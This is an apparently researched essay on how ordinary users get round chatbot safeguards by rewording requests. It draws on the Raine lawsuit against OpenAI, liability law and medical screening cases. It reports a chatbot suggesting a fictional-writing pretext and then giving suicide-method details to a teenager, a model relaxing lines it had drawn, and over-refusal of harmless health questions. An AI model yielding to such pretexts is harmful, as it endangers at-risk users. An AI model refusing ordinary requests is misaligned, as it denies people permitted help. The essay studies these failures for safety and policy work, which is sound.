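# When ordinary users get round AI safeguards by rewording: lessons from medicine

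## What casual circumvention is and why tests for attackers miss it

Casual circumvention means getting past an AI system's safeguards through ordinary behaviour, most often by rewording a request, without technical skill or any intent to attack the system. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot that has been instructed not to give out homework answers. A thirteen-year-old asks for the answer to question 6, and the chatbot declines and offers a hint. The pupil then asks for a worked example with the same numbers, and the chatbot works through it line by line, ending with the answer to question 6. The pupil may have been cheating or may have wanted to see how to solve such a problem, and might have trouble saying which.

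Getting a homework answer this way does little harm, but the same sequence can give a person in distress information that helps them hurt themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that this happened to him. Most safety testing starts from a different kind of case. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes testing that focuses on universal and adversarial harms, in which testers check whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, with no particular user in mind.

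### Refusals, filters and monitoring

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a system giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, as technical interventions developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The wider definition also includes a school's instructions to its homework chatbot, or an age limit on an account.

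Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by estimating what should come next. Developers train the model further so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, declining all or part of them. This training changes how likely different replies are, rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to check. Because the model relies mostly on the wording of a request, rewording it can change the reply even when the user's underlying need is the same. An overt cue, a word or phrase that obviously suggests harm, tends to trigger a refusal.

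A dangerous request may contain none of the cues that suggest danger, and a harmless one may be full of them. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Developers' own tests find little over-refusal in recent models. In the pre-release tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused 0.34% of harmless single requests on sensitive topics in the company's consumer app. However, those tests used prepared prompts, which differ from a remark about ageing in the middle of a long personal conversation.

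A model can also give a safe completion, a reply that helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful part. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs. Replies with general information but no actionable detail cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's actual motivation had almost no effect on how participants felt about a reply.

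Filters, usually called classifiers, are separate programs that run alongside the model and look for harmful content. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and another reads the request and the reply together and can block the reply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can also add instructions that steer the model's answer when a classifier detects likely misuse.

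Monitoring works on a larger scale and more slowly. Anthropic summarises interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate, and it can warn a user or close an account. If a user rewords a question in a new conversation the next day, the model and its filters may treat them as a new person, so only a system that keeps some record across conversations can link the two requests.

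### Intent, skill and awareness

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its rules. Ordinary rewording is a change of phrasing, stated purpose or level of detail that an untrained person would make without being told to. The same text can be either one, so the difference has to lie in what the user intends towards the safeguard, how skilled they are, and whether they know the safeguard exists.

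| Person | Intention towards the safeguard | Skill in getting round it | Awareness of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | To defeat it | High, with techniques kept and combined | Full, often including how the layers work |
| Curious teenager | To get an answer, perhaps to see what happens | Low | Partial: some questions bring refusals |
| Person in crisis | Often none at all | Low | Anywhere from none to full |
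| Professional wrongly refused | To clear up a misunderstanding | Low, despite expertise in their own subject | Full after the first refusal |

These are matters of degree. A teenager who starts collecting phrasings that work and trading them with friends is moving towards the first row.

The person in crisis is the hardest to classify, because intending to get round a safeguard differs from intending to cause harm. Someone may seriously mean to hurt themselves without thinking about the chatbot's rules. Tests for attackers treat the two intentions as one, which is reasonable because a person who wants help with a weapon also wants to get past the refusal. The person in crisis is also an at-risk user, someone whom the requested help could seriously harm because of their present state, age or history. Many teenagers are at-risk users too, and the professional could be one as well.

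Circumvention that takes little skill can still be dangerous. *Speak Easy*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that simple, everyday interactions can elicit harmful answers that are informative and actionable.

Users do not always know that they are getting round a safeguard, because some refusals are hard to recognise. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred blunt refusals because the gentler ones, which changed the subject within otherwise normal paragraphs, were "camouflage". A person who receives such a reply and asks again may think that the first answer missed the point.

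### What the attacker model assumes

A threat model states whom a defence must stop and what it protects. *PropensityBench (2025)*, a test of whether AI agents misuse tools under pressure, lists the usual parts as the actor, the actor's goals and capabilities, and the assets to protect. The AI Security Institute advises developers to name the threat actors they have considered and the assumptions they made when they state what their safeguards must achieve.

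Clymer and colleagues describe one such model in unusual detail. Their actor is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. To estimate how safeguards affect this person, the developer recruits a red team, people with an incentive to evade the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests. The team tries to make the estimated risk as high as possible. For each member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards, adds time for the account bans the member would have received, and extrapolates a curve. The developer compares the curve with an estimate of how long real novices would persist. Safeguards succeed in this scheme by making misuse take more effort than most such people are willing to make.

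That is a sensible way to think about a would-be mass murderer, but by definition it leaves out anyone who asks three times in one evening and then stops.

An attack test scores a model on the worst answer an attacker can get. In the multi-turn jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker adapts its approach over a conversation. It has a fixed number of attempts, *n*, and the model fails if any of them gets unsafe help. If the pass rate, the probability that one attempt gets a harmful answer, is 2% and attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Ordinary users have no fixed number of attempts. How many they make depends on the persistence rate, the probability that a refused user tries again, which an attack test does not measure.

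A safeguard that experts cannot break in weeks should also hold against a tired teenager if both ask for the same things and a grader would recognise the harm in both cases, but often neither condition is met. Kempermann and colleagues took health and finance questions that anyone might ask, collected answers from three leading models of 2025, and had another model score each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's circumstances attached. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". Adding the details that users said they would be likely to disclose to the prompt did not close the gap. The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate their automated judge against human raters, but the direction was the same across all three models and both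 subjects. A red team asking such questions might not count any of those answers as a success.

In the attacker model, the attacker and the victim are also different people. Account bans, reports to the police and other deterrents make sense in that case. When the user is the person at risk, they burden the person the safeguard is supposed to protect. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a professional expected that someone already hopeless would read a refusal as a sign that even the AI did not want to help. One user had gone to Google's Gemini for guidance after refusals from ChatGPT.

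Some newer taxonomies include users who mean no harm. *When Coding Agents Get Arms (2026)*, which concerns AI agents whose actions have physical effects, distinguishes malicious users from "benign-unaware" users, who have a legitimate goal and do not realise that their instruction is dangerous. A person in crisis fits neither category, because they are not malicious but may understand the danger.

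Finally, an attacker's second wording is usually a pretext, whereas an ordinary user may be telling the truth both times. A nurse asks a blunt question, gets a refusal, and adds that she needs the answer for work. A student writing a novel about suicide may also be thinking about suicide, and detecting lies would not help there because both accounts are true. *Useless but Safe? (2026)* describes a test in which a simulated user with a benign purpose rephrases a refused question to make that purpose clearer. The right response in that test is to help, but someone at risk could send the same message. Independent verification, which means checking a person's statement against a source they do not control, would establish whether the nurse is a nurse, but not how she is feeling.

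### How far current tests reach beyond attackers

Developers test for more than attacks. Anthropic writes that the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity "target misuse by bad actors", but its wider tests include harmless and ambiguous requests and conversations about self-harm. In an earlier account of its self-harm tests, Anthropic gave fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as examples of ambiguous cases. OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, and it runs separate evaluations for users under 18.

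The results suggest that the problem is in longer exchanges. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single requests that might signal a risk of suicide or self-harm. Over whole conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases (±14 points). With the consumer app's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, the figure was 94% (±7 points). Anthropic's reviewers also noted that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which is the weakness that rewording a request would expose. In election-related tests, however, the model generally kept refusing when a user repeatedly reframed the same request.

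These simulated users are still somewhat like attackers, because they start with objectives and tactics. Policy experts at Anthropic write these along with a persona, and another model plays the part. Real people in distress often have no settled objective, and what they want can change from one message to the next.

### Good users and badly fitted rules

Computer security ran into this problem earlier. In *Circumvention of Security: Good Users Do Bad Things* (2013), Jim Blythe, Ross Koppel and Sean Smith argued that well-meaning people also break security rules, contrary to the textbook view that only bad people do. Their hospital examples, which they extended in later fieldwork with Vijay Kothari, include clinicians who shared passwords on sticky notes and put foam cups over the proximity sensors meant to log out unattended computers. On some teams, the most junior member had the job of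 tapping a key so that nobody's session expired. These clinicians were trying to treat patients. They argue that when a whole ward adopts a workaround, it is evidence that the rule does not fit the work, and that punishing the staff does not fix the rule.

*Mismorphism*, by the same group, collects a large number of such incidents and proposes a common cause. A mismorphism is a mapping that fails to preserve structure, as when a system's categories don't match the distinctions that matter to its users. Applied to chatbots, the idea is that refusals map wording to danger, and do so badly when a safe need is expressed in alarming words or a dangerous need in mild ones.

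The analogy has a limit that matters for design. A clinician's workaround usually serves a purpose that the hospital shares, so the remedy is often to loosen or redesign the rule. When a person in crisis gets an answer by rewording the question, the safeguard depended too much on phrasing, but withholding the answer may still have been right.

Medicine is the closer comparison for that harder case. Doctors and pharmacists have long asked screening questions of people who know which answer will get them what they want, and who will bear the harm themselves if that answer is false. Some patients do give false answers on online pharmacies' questionnaires. Clinicians have advantages that a chatbot usually lacks, including a medical record and a patient in the room. They also know that checks can make people less honest. A therapist told Tang and colleagues that after she had to escalate some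 clients' suicidal intent, those clients decided to tell her nothing more in case she called the police again.

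## Court cases over users who got round a chatbot's safeguards

When a person is harmed after getting round a chatbot's safeguards, a court may have to decide who is responsible. The company's lawyers may call the person's behaviour an attack on the system or a breach of the terms of use. The family's lawyers may call it a foreseeable use, one the company should have expected when it designed the product.

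These labels have different tests, and all of them can apply to one message. Whether it was an attack depends on what the user was trying to do to the safeguard. A single false reason after a refusal is weak evidence of an attack, because people also give false reasons out of embarrassment. A user can breach the terms without any particular intention, and without ever having opened them. Foreseeability depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about how people behave. The pupil who got a homework answer by asking for a worked example was hardly attacking the safeguard, but may still have broken the school's rules, and any teacher could have predicted the request.

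### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, set out their allegations in its *Complaint* (2025) and expanded them that October in its *First Amended Complaint*. Both quote Adam's chats at length, but the lawyers chose the quotations and no trial has tested them.

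According to the complaint, Adam began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December 2024. Over the next few months he asked about methods, and ChatGPT answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and then answered his follow-up questions. On this account, Adam got many of the harmful answers without having to get round a refusal.

ChatGPT did refuse in one exchange, around 21 March 2025. It had answered a question about methods and offered to help further if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, it refused and gave crisis resources. Adam replied that he was working on a character, and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave him the details. The complaint alleges that he had used them in a suicide attempt by early the next morning.

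Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols". That may go too far, since a teenager can think of using fiction as an excuse without help. Still, ChatGPT had proposed the purpose that got him the answer. It did so shortly before, in a reply that also allowed that he might be asking for himself. He had already told it more than once that he was going to kill himself.

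In the final conversation, as the complaint quotes it, Adam sent a photograph of what he had prepared. ChatGPT assessed it and told him, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." Rewording does not explain that answer, because Adam did not claim in that conversation to be writing anything.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age as 16. The moderation system scored the last photograph 0%. If those figures are right, OpenAI had plenty of evidence about Adam's state, but ChatGPT kept replying.

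The lawyers also cite OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, and 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it over several turns. The complaint does not show that both tests used the same requests, so the length of the conversation may explain only part of the drop. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions.

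### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, or from his using it in ways that were unauthorised, unintended, improper or impossible to foresee. OpenAI pointed to terms that bar teenagers from using the service without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). It also cited a rule that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

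OpenAI also made factual arguments. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers also argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. OpenAI wrote in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

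Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that Insurance Journal (2025) printed, he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The complaint describes one exchange in which Adam gave a false purpose, while OpenAI alleges that he did so repeatedly. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the original complaint, concluded that he "routinely jailbroke the model". The quoted exchange does not support that, because Adam's reply was only a few words long and took up a suggestion that ChatGPT had made. He may well have wanted to get past the refusal, but he showed no skill in doing it. If the full transcripts show that he used the same excuse for weeks, they would support OpenAI's charge of deliberate evasion, but doing so would have needed no expertise.

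The figure of 100 referrals could help either side. It suggests that the safeguards were working much of the time and that Adam had many chances to turn to someone else. But it also suggests that ChatGPT responded to the danger more than 100 times, which makes it harder to argue that one remark about a character hid the danger.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence by early December 2026. In February a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's report from a hearing (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).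 The latest reported step came on 4 August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Another case could produce a ruling first. Daily Journal (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits to the claims that Meta had recently settled. The states never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of use, so a defence based on a user's breach of those terms should carry less weight in their suits.

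### Sam Nelson, and the difference between rewording and looser rules

Sam Nelson died at 19 after taking a combination of drugs that, his parents allege, ChatGPT had told him to take. He had used the chatbot since high school and trusted it to help him experiment "safely", according to the complaint as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but stopped refusing after a change of model.

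If that is right, Nelson did not need better wording, because the safeguard itself had weakened. A term against bypassing safeguards would then hardly apply, although OpenAI could still rely on its other terms. The remedy would also differ, because the developer would have to restore refusals that were lost in the update to the new model, rather than make refusals depend less on phrasing.

An experiment can easily separate the effect of a user's wording from the effect of a change to the model. Researchers can send the same words to the old and new models several times each and attribute any consistent difference to the model. They can then measure the effect of wording by varying the words while using the same model. Court evidence seldom allows this separation, because the person's questions and the developer's rules both change over months of use.

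The Raine complaint alleges both causes. The exchange about the character is a case of rewording, since Adam changed his stated purpose within one conversation and got a different answer. But Edelson PC's amended complaint focuses more on OpenAI's rules. It quotes 2022 guidelines that required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which included instructions to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The amended complaint calls OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction from these changes.

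The lawyers read the 2022 rule more broadly than its text supports when they argue that it prohibited any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which would not obviously stop a model from talking with someone about how they felt. It would cover fiction, though, because a story can depict self-harm. Under the rule as written, claiming to be building a character should not have prevented a refusal, even for a real novelist.

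The later rules also did not permit what ChatGPT allegedly did. The plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that the 2025 version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. They point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February change. But his crisis was deepening over the same months and could account for much of the rise. To show that the looser rules caused the harmful answers, someone would have to run the same conversations under the earlier rules.

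### How product liability treats foreseeable misuse

Product liability law sets out when a maker must pay for harm its product caused. The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability. For strict liability, they must prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused Adam's death, but they need not prove that OpenAI was careless.

A court first has to accept that a chatbot is a product, since a company can argue that it provides a service or publishes speech. There is some precedent in an earlier suit over Character.AI, an app that offers chatbot companions, where a judge let most claims proceed and rejected a free-speech defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But that was an early-stage ruling in another court and does not bind California's judges. OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects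 online services from liability for content other people provide.

The plaintiffs then have to show that the design is defective. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. On consumer expectations, Edelson PC argues that nobody expects a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then instruct him in suicide. On risks and benefits, the firm argues that a safer design already existed, because ChatGPT reliably refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics.

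The copyright comparison is imperfect. A request for the full text of a named book is easy to recognise, but a novelist and a suicidal teenager can send the same question about a character. The comparison fits Adam's case better, because the chatbot could have used his earlier messages to distinguish him from a novelist.

Foreseeable use covers more than intended use. A chair's maker should expect people to stand on it to reach a shelf, and cannot escape responsibility for a seat that gives way by saying the chair was only meant for sitting. The maker has to anticipate the general kind of behaviour, but not the particular accident. A lot therefore depends on how each side describes what happened. The behaviour sounds entirely predictable if described as "a teenager gave a false reason after a refusal", but much less so if described as "a user spent months evading more than 100 referrals to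 help".

A maker can also plead misuse as a defence. Under California's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries in strict liability cases have been able to weigh the injured person's fault against the maker's. They judge a minor by the care expected of someone the same age.

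The plaintiffs must also prove causation, which may be harder than proving foreseeability. OpenAI will point to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. California courts have sometimes treated suicide as an independent act for which a merely negligent defendant is not liable. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), for example, the outcome depended on whether the person could still control the suicidal impulse. The Raines reply that ChatGPT supplied both the instructions and the encouragement.

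### Terms of use against ordinary behaviour

OpenAI's reliance on its terms is partly reasonable. A company cannot check whether each user who mentions a novel is writing one, and a published rule at least tells people what the service is not for. It can also seem unfair to hold a company responsible when a user lied to get past a warning. An online pharmacy has made a similar appeal to its terms.

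OpenAI's terms look weak as a complete defence, though. California's Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a car dealer that was strictly liable for a defect could not rely on contractual limits on its liability. California also lets minors cancel most contracts they make. Hyperdimensional, which is generally critical of American liability law, said the protection in OpenAI's terms "may well be blown apart".

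The terms also prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, so a suicidal person who asks about methods breaks them with the first question, even before rewording it.

OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards is also some evidence that it expected users to try. The February 2025 Model Spec, as quoted in the amended complaint, warned that the assistant might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions" and gave self-harm instructions as an example. ChatGPT's own offer to help with a piece of writing is further evidence of what OpenAI foresaw, but it is weaker than a document written by the company's staff because a model generated it.

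In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published findings from researchers who had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT usually gave warnings, then provided detailed plans once the researchers said the material was for a presentation or a school project. Given their date, the findings cannot show what OpenAI knew in March, but they make it harder for any developer to claim in a later case that this behaviour was unforeseeable. Because the researchers were adults testing the system, their results do not show how often real children do the same.

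OpenAI has made a related argument in a case where the victims were people other than the user. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the messages in the complaint are accurate, Adam had told ChatGPT his plans, so that argument would be harder to make in his case.

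The family's argument also has limits. A product sold to the public must allow for ordinary behaviour, but a harmful answer after a rewording does not always prove a defect. Weighing risks against benefits includes considering how a safer design would make the product worse for other users. Among other things, the Raines want the court to order fixed refusals on suicide methods "that cannot be circumvented". The chatbot would still have to recognise which questions are about suicide methods, and stricter refusals would turn away more novelists, nurses and worried parents.

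The family has the stronger argument on foreseeability. Giving a new reason after a refusal takes no skill, and OpenAI anticipated in its own rules that users would get round its safeguards. OpenAI's chances look better on causation and shared fault.

### What California's companion chatbot law requires

California has since written some duties into law. Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, after Adam's death. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT plausibly falls within the definition, which depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it.

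An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

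The law does not mention rewording or false purposes. An operator must refer a user to a crisis service when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, but a question about a fictional character may not express any. The law does not specify whether something the user wrote a week earlier still counts. The wider duty to prevent self-harm content applies even if the user has not expressed suicidal thoughts, so an operator whose protocol failed whenever a user mentioned fiction might be in breach. However, the law requires a protocol without specifying how well it must work.

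From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they issued. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 such referrals, which would have counted toward that total.

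## How patients get round screening and prescribing checks

Doctors and pharmacists had to rely on what people said about themselves long before chatbots did. Coroners and researchers have documented patients getting past screening and prescribing checks by giving the answer a form requires, going to another provider, leaving out the fact that would stop them, or asking for the same thing in a different way.

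### Giving the answer the form requires

Many British online pharmacies supply prescription medicines based on a questionnaire the customer fills in. A prescriber, who may never speak to the customer, approves or rejects the order.

Kim Robinson, who lived in Suffolk, had chronic pain and poor mental health, and had previously overdosed on her prescribed medicines. Someone close to her kept those medicines and limited how much she could have at once. In May 2024 she used an online pharmacy to order a medicine that her GP (family doctor) was not prescribing, and the pharmacy sent it directly to her. She died by suicide within a week. The coroner found in *Kim Robinson* (Parsley, 2025) that she had supplied "the required details, rather than her correct details". The court heard that the ordering process was a "tick-box" exercise.

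The arrangement at home was a sensible safeguard, but it covered only one source of medicine. The online prescriber did not know about it and could not see her GP records. The inquest heard that he would have refused the order if he had seen them. Parsley does not specify which details were false or say whether an earlier answer had stopped the order. Her case therefore shows that a form with false details could be accepted, but not that she had learned from a refusal.

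After Robinson's death the prescriber, a GP, suggested five changes. One was to ask every customer whether they had ever had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Another was to let online prescribers see at least a summary of the patient's records. He said he would not have prescribed if all five had been in place. The new question would still have relied on Robinson's honesty, but the records would have shown her history whatever she wrote.

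The British consumer organisation Which? tested the same weakness deliberately for *Health? or Hype?* (2026). A researcher posed as a new patient seeking weight-loss injections. The researcher gave a genuine weight, which was too low to qualify under the drug's licence without a related health condition, and falsely claimed to have one. The researcher also gave a fake address for the GP. Four pharmacies sent the injections without checking either claim. Four others would not offer a consultation without genuine GP details, and two asked for documents proving the condition. Voy, one of the four that sent the injections, said that it prescribes at that weight even without a related condition, so the false claim about the condition may have made no difference there.

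Another of the four, ZAVA, replied that it relied on the "integrity and honesty" of its patients and that giving false information broke its terms. OpenAI similarly appeals to its terms in its misuse defence in the Raine case. GPs routinely rely on patients' honesty too, but ZAVA had reason to expect that some customers would lie, because it had given much the same answer after an earlier undercover purchase, which Which?'s *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately* describes. Its terms also don't stop the medicine from being sent to a patient who lies. The General Pharmaceutical Council, the regulator that tightened its rules for online pharmacies in 2025, says that clinicians should not rely solely on what a patient tells them.

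The buyer was a researcher, so the test shows how easily a false answer can pass but doesn't measure how many patients give one. The same false story succeeded at some pharmacies and failed at others, mainly because some asked for something the customer could not simply type in.

*Online Pharmacies Selling Prescription Drugs* (Long, Kumaran and colleagues, 2022), a review of 46 articles, found that some websites use questionnaires with the answers already selected. A customer can submit one without understanding the questions, and so could pass the check without deciding to lie. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT similarly supplied him with an acceptable answer when it offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

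### Going from one provider to the next

Ania Sohail bought the same prescription medicine online seven times while she was an inpatient on a psychiatric ward near Manchester. She died in June 2021 after an overdose of it. She used four pharmacies according to the coroner's report, *Ania Sohail* (McKenna, 2023), but five according to *Coroner's Regulation 28 Report* (2023), an article by the PDA, a British pharmacists' association.

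With each order, Sohail denied having a mental disorder and refused to let the prescriber share information with her GP. She had the medicine sent to her home, which concealed that she was in hospital. The prescribers accepted this without question, and McKenna found that they would have decided differently if they had known the truth.

Each pharmacy had its own checks against supplying too much to one person, but Sohail's seven orders were spread across four pharmacies. That is an average of fewer than two each, which may not have looked excessive to any one of them. Staff on her ward knew she had already overdosed on the medicine twice that year. According to the PDA, her GPs knew nothing about the purchases until the hospital told them of her death.

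Sohail's refusal to allow contact with a GP was the only answer that might have alerted a prescriber, because the prescriber could see it and did not have to work out whether it was true. The PDA now advises pharmacists to treat such a refusal as a warning sign and call the patient.

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government warned repeatedly to better regulate supply of drugs online after series of deaths* (2023) found that coroners had raised concerns about the online supply of drugs 20 times since 2013. Some of those cases involved illegal sellers, whose sales would not have appeared in a record shared among legitimate pharmacies. Duncan Rudkin, the regulator's chief executive, told the journal that each provider could be handling its own transactions reasonably well while "nobody's in a position to put the whole picture together".

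Chatbot developers have the same difficulty when a user opens a new conversation or moves to a competitor. Even a genuine document may not solve it. Long and colleagues note that a customer can send one valid prescription to several online pharmacies, each of which might check it and find nothing wrong.

The *Susan Karakoc Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024) describes a woman who made more than 100 purchases in a little over a year from websites set up to sell prescription medicines. We can learn little about the persistence rate from cases like this, because it measures what people do after a refusal. McKenna doesn't mention any pharmacy refusing an order, so Sohail may have changed pharmacies because she expected a refusal, not because she had received one.

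In South Africa, people can buy some products containing codeine, an opioid painkiller, without a prescription. Pharmacy staff keep these products behind the counter and often ask questions before selling them. Regular buyers hear similar questions repeatedly and can learn which answers lead to a sale.

The evidence for that learning is indirect and comes from pharmacy staff. *The misuse of codeine containing medicines* (Bronkhorst, Adamjee and Poka, 2024) surveyed 89 pharmacists and pharmacy assistants in Johannesburg. Almost all (94%) recognised that customers could buy codeine from several pharmacies. The signs that most often made them suspicious were asking for a particular brand (42%), a history of misuse or addiction (38%) and moving between pharmacies (32%).

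A request for a brand is an overt cue but a poor one, because many people with ordinary headaches ask for the brand they know, and an experienced buyer can avoid naming it. More than three-quarters of the staff surveyed were confident that they could identify misuse, even though Bronkhorst and colleagues knew of no validated screening tool for it. Staff would seldom find out about customers who had learned to give convincing answers, so those customers would not have reduced that confidence. Only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and a survey of staff cannot measure how many customers rehearse what they say.

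When the staff did suspect misuse, their most common response was to supply that customer less often, which works only if the customer can't buy elsewhere.

### Leaving out what might cause trouble

Most patients have at some point kept something from a clinician. Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 American adults in two online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things (*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 2018). In the first sample, whose average age was 36, 81% said they had, compared with 61% in the second, whose members were all 50 or over.

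Respondents most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (46% and 31% in the two samples) or that they hadn't understood the instructions (32% and 24%). Fewer hid that they took someone else's prescription medicine (14% and 9%). These figures count anyone who had withheld the information even once, and the samples were volunteers from online panels. Levy and colleagues suspect that the true rates are higher, because people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from a survey.

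In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) asked the same respondents about more dangerous situations: depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 48% in the younger sample and 40% in the older one had kept at least one from a clinician. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, the figures were 38% and 37%. The similarity of the results across samples so different in age is reassuring, although neither sample was fully representative of the country.

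Clinicians can at least ask patients for relevant facts. A chatbot often answers without asking anything about the user, so the user can leave out the same facts without deciding to hide them.

Screening questions about suicidal thoughts can miss many people who later die by suicide. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. On average, only 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. The figure was 46% for current and former psychiatric patients and 22% for everyone else. Results ranged from 0 to 97% across the studies, so the average is only a rough guide.

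Many of the other 59% may have answered truthfully. The studies that tracked people forward in time did so for about nine years on average, and many of those who died may have had no such thoughts when they were assessed. To learn about concealment, researchers need a shorter gap between the answer and the event, and preferably the person's own explanation.

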